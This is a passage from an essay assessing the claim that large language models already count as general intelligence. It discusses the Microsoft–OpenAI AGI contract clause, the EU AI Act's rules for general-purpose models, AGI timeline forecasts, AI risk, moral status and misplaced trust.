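Chen and colleagues expect their conclusion to matter well beyond AI research. In the closing passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they predict that the arrival of intelligent machines will change how people understand the mind and their own standing. Belkin told Johnson that we face the prospect of "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained". According to the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's summary of Chen's talk, *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, only people had general intelligence until LLMs came along.

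The historical claim is doubtful. Early humans shared Europe and Asia with Neanderthals until about 40,000 years ago. Neanderthals made complicated tools, hunted large animals together and cared for their injured, so they would probably pass any test of breadth and depth that suited their way of life. If apes have general intelligence too, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel presume, humans have never been the only species with it.

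If the criterion were accepted, LLMs would be the first general intelligence that people built and that has no brain, body or childhood. Psychologists would learn that general intelligence requires none of these. This lesson depends on the commentary being right. Someone who thinks LLMs only imitate intelligence can still learn from them what an imitation can do, but can't use them to determine what intelligence requires.

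The authors' practical conclusions depend much less on the criterion. Bergen told Johnson that the gap in our understanding of LLMs "grows more important as the systems grow more capable", which is true whatever we call the systems. Johnson also reports that the group considers responsible design and shared governance urgent because AI is becoming more autonomous. The group denies that autonomy is part of intelligence, so this recommendation can't follow from its claim that LLMs are intelligent.

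Danks argued for responsible design in an earlier interview, UC San Diego's *AI Creeps Closer to Human Agency*, without saying that AGI had arrived. He worried about systems that affect the world with no human in between, and he said safety is part of what makes a product better. He also said that ample research shows constraints increase innovation. That claim is too general, because a badly designed rule can delay a useful product, but his argument for responsible design doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence.

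### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

The word "AGI" had its clearest practical effect in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that in 2019 OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

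OpenAI's charter was too vague to establish when AGI had been achieved. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Almost no human could generate that much profit, so by the commentary's reasoning the ability to do so isn't a test of general intelligence.

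In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Several rights depended on the result. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that removed most of this dependence.

| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
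| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, until AGI | On any company's cloud |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
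| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself | Subject to limits on computing until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |

The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read this as the end of the AGI clause. They are right about the payments, and the exclusive rights have also ended. But the announcement does not mention the expert panel or the research methods, so AGI may still affect Microsoft's rights to those methods. If so, a verified declaration of AGI could now end those rights about four years early at most.

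The commentary appeared while the older contract terms were still in force. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The commentary could not trigger the AGI clause, because only OpenAI could declare that it had achieved AGI.

If OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI and the panel had judged its models by the human-standard criterion, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its rights to the research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but kept its licence to the models. If the panel had instead required a full score on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, Microsoft would have kept all of these. Scientific American had asked in November 2025 how such a panel would decide, and the companies had not published the definition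 the panel would apply.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have had a similar trigger. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The filings GeekWire examined include a milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay, but its description is redacted. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not "doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", but that doesn't rule out a deal in which reaching AGI triggers a payment.

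Citing the Financial Times, Zhang (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the beginning of August, although OpenAI had neither gone public nor made the required technical breakthrough. Amazon agreed to pay after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract. The companies thus found it easier to rely on dates, caps and new negotiations than on a definition of AGI.

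### Laws about general-purpose models

A law can regulate general systems without deciding whether they are AGI, as the European Union's AI Act does. The Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which must display "significant generality" and be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", according to the definition reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. These requirements are close to the commentary's breadth and depth. *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, also bases the definition on functional characteristics, much as Chen and colleagues do.

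The Act's standard is much lower, however, and does not compare models with people. According to *EU AI Act*, the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of developers' obligations, a model is general-purpose under the law if it was trained on a large amount of data in the usual way and has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Models of that size can run on a phone. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines instead use the amount of computing in training, but set the threshold at about what a model of that size would need.

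Four examples show where the two standards agree and differ:

| System | General-purpose model under the Act? | Generally intelligent by the commentary's criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program | No | No |
| A small LLM on a phone | Probably | Probably not |
| A leading LLM on sale in 2026 | Yes | Yes, according to Chen and colleagues |
| An equally capable LLM that its developer has so far used only for research | No | Yes, by the same argument |

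The last row follows from an exception for models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer's legal duties therefore change when its model goes on sale, even though the model is no more intelligent than it was the day before.

The EU AI Act imposes further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, which has applied since August 2025, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, similarly covers developers of general models trained with more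 than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

None of these duties starts when a model becomes AGI, so accepting the commentary's criterion would not change them. The criterion would also make a poor legal trigger, because developers need to know in advance which rules apply to them, and Chen and colleagues say that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. A threshold based on the number of operations is also arbitrary and may miss a capable model that needed little computing, but an engineer can calculate that number before training begins.

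### When AGI arrives

If the criterion were accepted, AGI would already have arrived. Estimates based on other definitions still range over decades. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a summary of a January 2026 discussion at Davos, reports that Amodei still expected AI to reach the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields in 2026 or 2027.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, about a much stricter milestone, in which AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

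| Milestone | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Competent performance on almost any information task that people can describe and score | Already reached in 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| Enough breadth and depth by the standard for an individual person | Already reached in February 2026 | Chen and colleagues |
| The level of a Nobel laureate across many fields | 2026 or 2027 | Amodei |
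| The mental tasks that people ordinarily manage | An even chance by 2028 | Legg |
| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 or 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute's two groups |

The last milestone requires the composite human, and an especially accomplished one. The word "every" means that the slowest occupation determines the date. Suppose that AI outperforms these professionals in half of the occupations in 2030, in 95% of them in 2038 and in the last one in 2050. Three forecasters who all foresaw this could predict AGI in 2030, 2038 and 2050 respectively, only because they define AGI differently.

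However, definitions don't explain all the differences. Amodei's milestone seems harder than Legg's, yet he expects it sooner, so the two must also disagree about how fast AI will improve or which abilities will come first.

The institute's dates are conditional on the milestone arriving by 2100, so they are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. If an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century, a conditional median of 2050 means only a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. But the institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before that autumn's models solved unfamiliar games and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so some members may now expect the milestone sooner.

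Accepting the human-standard criterion is no reason to change any of these other dates. A translator deciding whether to retrain still needs a forecast about translation, and a government planning for unemployment still needs one for the occupations in which its citizens work, because neither forecast follows from the claim that AGI arrived in 2026.

### Which systems are dangerous

General intelligence in the commentary's sense requires neither independent goals nor superhuman ability, so it doesn't imply the dangers people associate with either. A system that only answers questions could have it. Such a system could still be dangerous, since it might tell someone how to make a nerve agent.

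Danks's warning about systems that act with no human in between also applies to simple programs without general intelligence, which can do great harm too. In August 2012, faulty software that could only trade shares ran for about 45 minutes at the American firm Knight Capital and lost some $440 million. When assessing a particular system, it is more useful to know what it can do, what it is allowed to do and who can stop it than whether it counts as AGI.

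Comparing a model with one person can also hide risks. A person can do one job at a time, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies share the same weaknesses. If two doctors each miss 5% of the cases of some disease and their mistakes are independent, the pair will miss only 0.25%. If a model misses 5% and a second copy checks its work, the two may still miss 5%. Real doctors' mistakes are not fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone, but a second doctor usually helps more than a second copy.

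Employers and regulators have designed many safeguards around the ways people fail. A driving test lasts less than an hour because an examiner can infer a good deal about someone's driving from seeing them handle a few junctions safely. An LLM's uneven abilities make such inferences less reliable, so testers need to try it on the particular tasks it will do, worded in many ways.

Uncertain cases may also need separate treatment. In the longer version of the letter, which Marcus published, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write that people who assessed controversial news sources often withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while LLMs tended to give confident verdicts even after a warning that the evidence was uncertain. LLMs do not do this with every kind of question, since Gemini 4 Argon usually declined factual questions it could not answer correctly. But where a model is overconfident,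 asking it to refer doubtful cases to a person would be a poor safeguard, because it would not identify them as doubtful. It would be safer to decide in advance which kinds of case a person must see.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A dog has it and a bicycle doesn't, even though it can be wrong to damage someone's bicycle. Intelligence doesn't determine moral status. Newborn babies can't reason as adults do, but nobody thinks this makes it acceptable to hurt them. In 1789 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

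Intelligence may not be enough for moral status either. The imaginary oracle that answers every question might feel nothing, and if nothing could go well or badly for it, it is hard to see how anyone could harm it. According to Salvaggio, Chen and colleagues stress that we can't know what it is like to be an LLM, if it is like anything. Their criterion leaves that question open because it concerns what a system can do.

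Functionalism can be a theory of both intelligence and consciousness, but a functionalist may still have to answer the two questions differently, because the functions that matter for consciousness may differ from those that matter for solving problems. A mouse can probably feel pain but cannot summarise a contract, while an LLM might be able to summarise a contract without being able to feel pain.

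Some philosophers nevertheless think that people should already consider the welfare of AI systems. The best-known argument is in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, including David Chalmers and Jonathan Birch. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, meaning able to pursue goals through something like their own beliefs, desires and reflection. Either feature might be enough for moral status. They don't claim that any existing system is conscious, but they want AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start looking for evidence and prepare policies.

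The commentary provides little support for either route. It doesn't argue that LLMs are conscious, and it concedes that they don't form independent goals. The case for considering their welfare depends instead on how we should act when we are uncertain whether they can suffer. Even a small chance that they can may justify a precaution that has few drawbacks. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it was highly uncertain about their moral status.

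Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued against this approach in an essay the same year. He saw no evidence that present systems are conscious and feared that people would campaign for the rights of machines that only seem conscious. His worry is reasonable, because a company can train a model to sound distressed or contented. But this is a reason to look for better evidence than what the model says, as Long, Sebo and colleagues also want to do.

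The word "AGI" could influence this debate even though the argument doesn't justify that influence. Salvaggio thinks the public often takes it to mean a self-aware system, one that knows that it knows things. People who heard that AGI had arrived might start to feel sorry for chatbots, or rely on their judgement, because they believed the systems were self-aware, which the commentary never claimed.

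### Misplaced trust

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus warn most directly that, as scientists and institutions come to rely on AI, overestimating what it can do "risks misallocating trust, responsibility, and authority". Salvaggio fears that a lonely person may feel understood by a chatbot while becoming more isolated, and that institutions will give machines decisions that require discernment. People normally earn the trust to make such decisions by explaining their reasoning, consulting others and letting them object.

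Meeting the human-standard criterion gives little reason to trust an LLM. A person can have general intelligence and still be dishonest, or unqualified for a particular job, as a historian is for surgery. We trust surgeons because they have trained, passed examinations and worked under supervision, and because they are answerable for their mistakes. If we held LLMs to the same standard, we would ask for evidence of competence in each job before giving it to them.

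The critics worry that readers will not understand the criterion this way, which is plausible because "AGI" has so many meanings. A manager who reads that AGI has arrived may imagine the reliable worker described in OpenAI's charter rather than a system with the unusual strengths and weaknesses that Chen and colleagues describe. The critics do not test whether the label has this effect. Researchers could do so by giving two groups the same model, telling only one group that it is AGI, and comparing how often each group accepts the model's wrong answers.

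Rejecting the label may also mislead people. Someone who believes an LLM only rearranges its training data may not expect it to find a new weakness in a bank's software, and may take too few precautions. The AI Now Institute complains that enthusiasts and people who warn of catastrophe both support a vision of AI with supreme capabilities. The commentary could weaken that vision, because it is hard to present AGI as all-powerful if it has already arrived and can't remember yesterday's conversation without notes.

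An article in *Science* avoids the label "AGI". According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre, the article proposes that people stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. This is sensible advice for anyone choosing a system for a particular job, but it doesn't answer Chen and colleagues' question.

Responsibility is a separate matter from trust. Chen and colleagues say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility and that LLMs lack the human kind, so on their own account, calling a model AGI doesn't make it responsible for what it does. Danks has worked on whether AI could help decide who gets treated first on a battlefield or after a disaster, when there may be too few experienced people to make such decisions. A hospital using such a system would need to know how well it sorts patients, and would still be responsible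 for the decision to treat some of them last.
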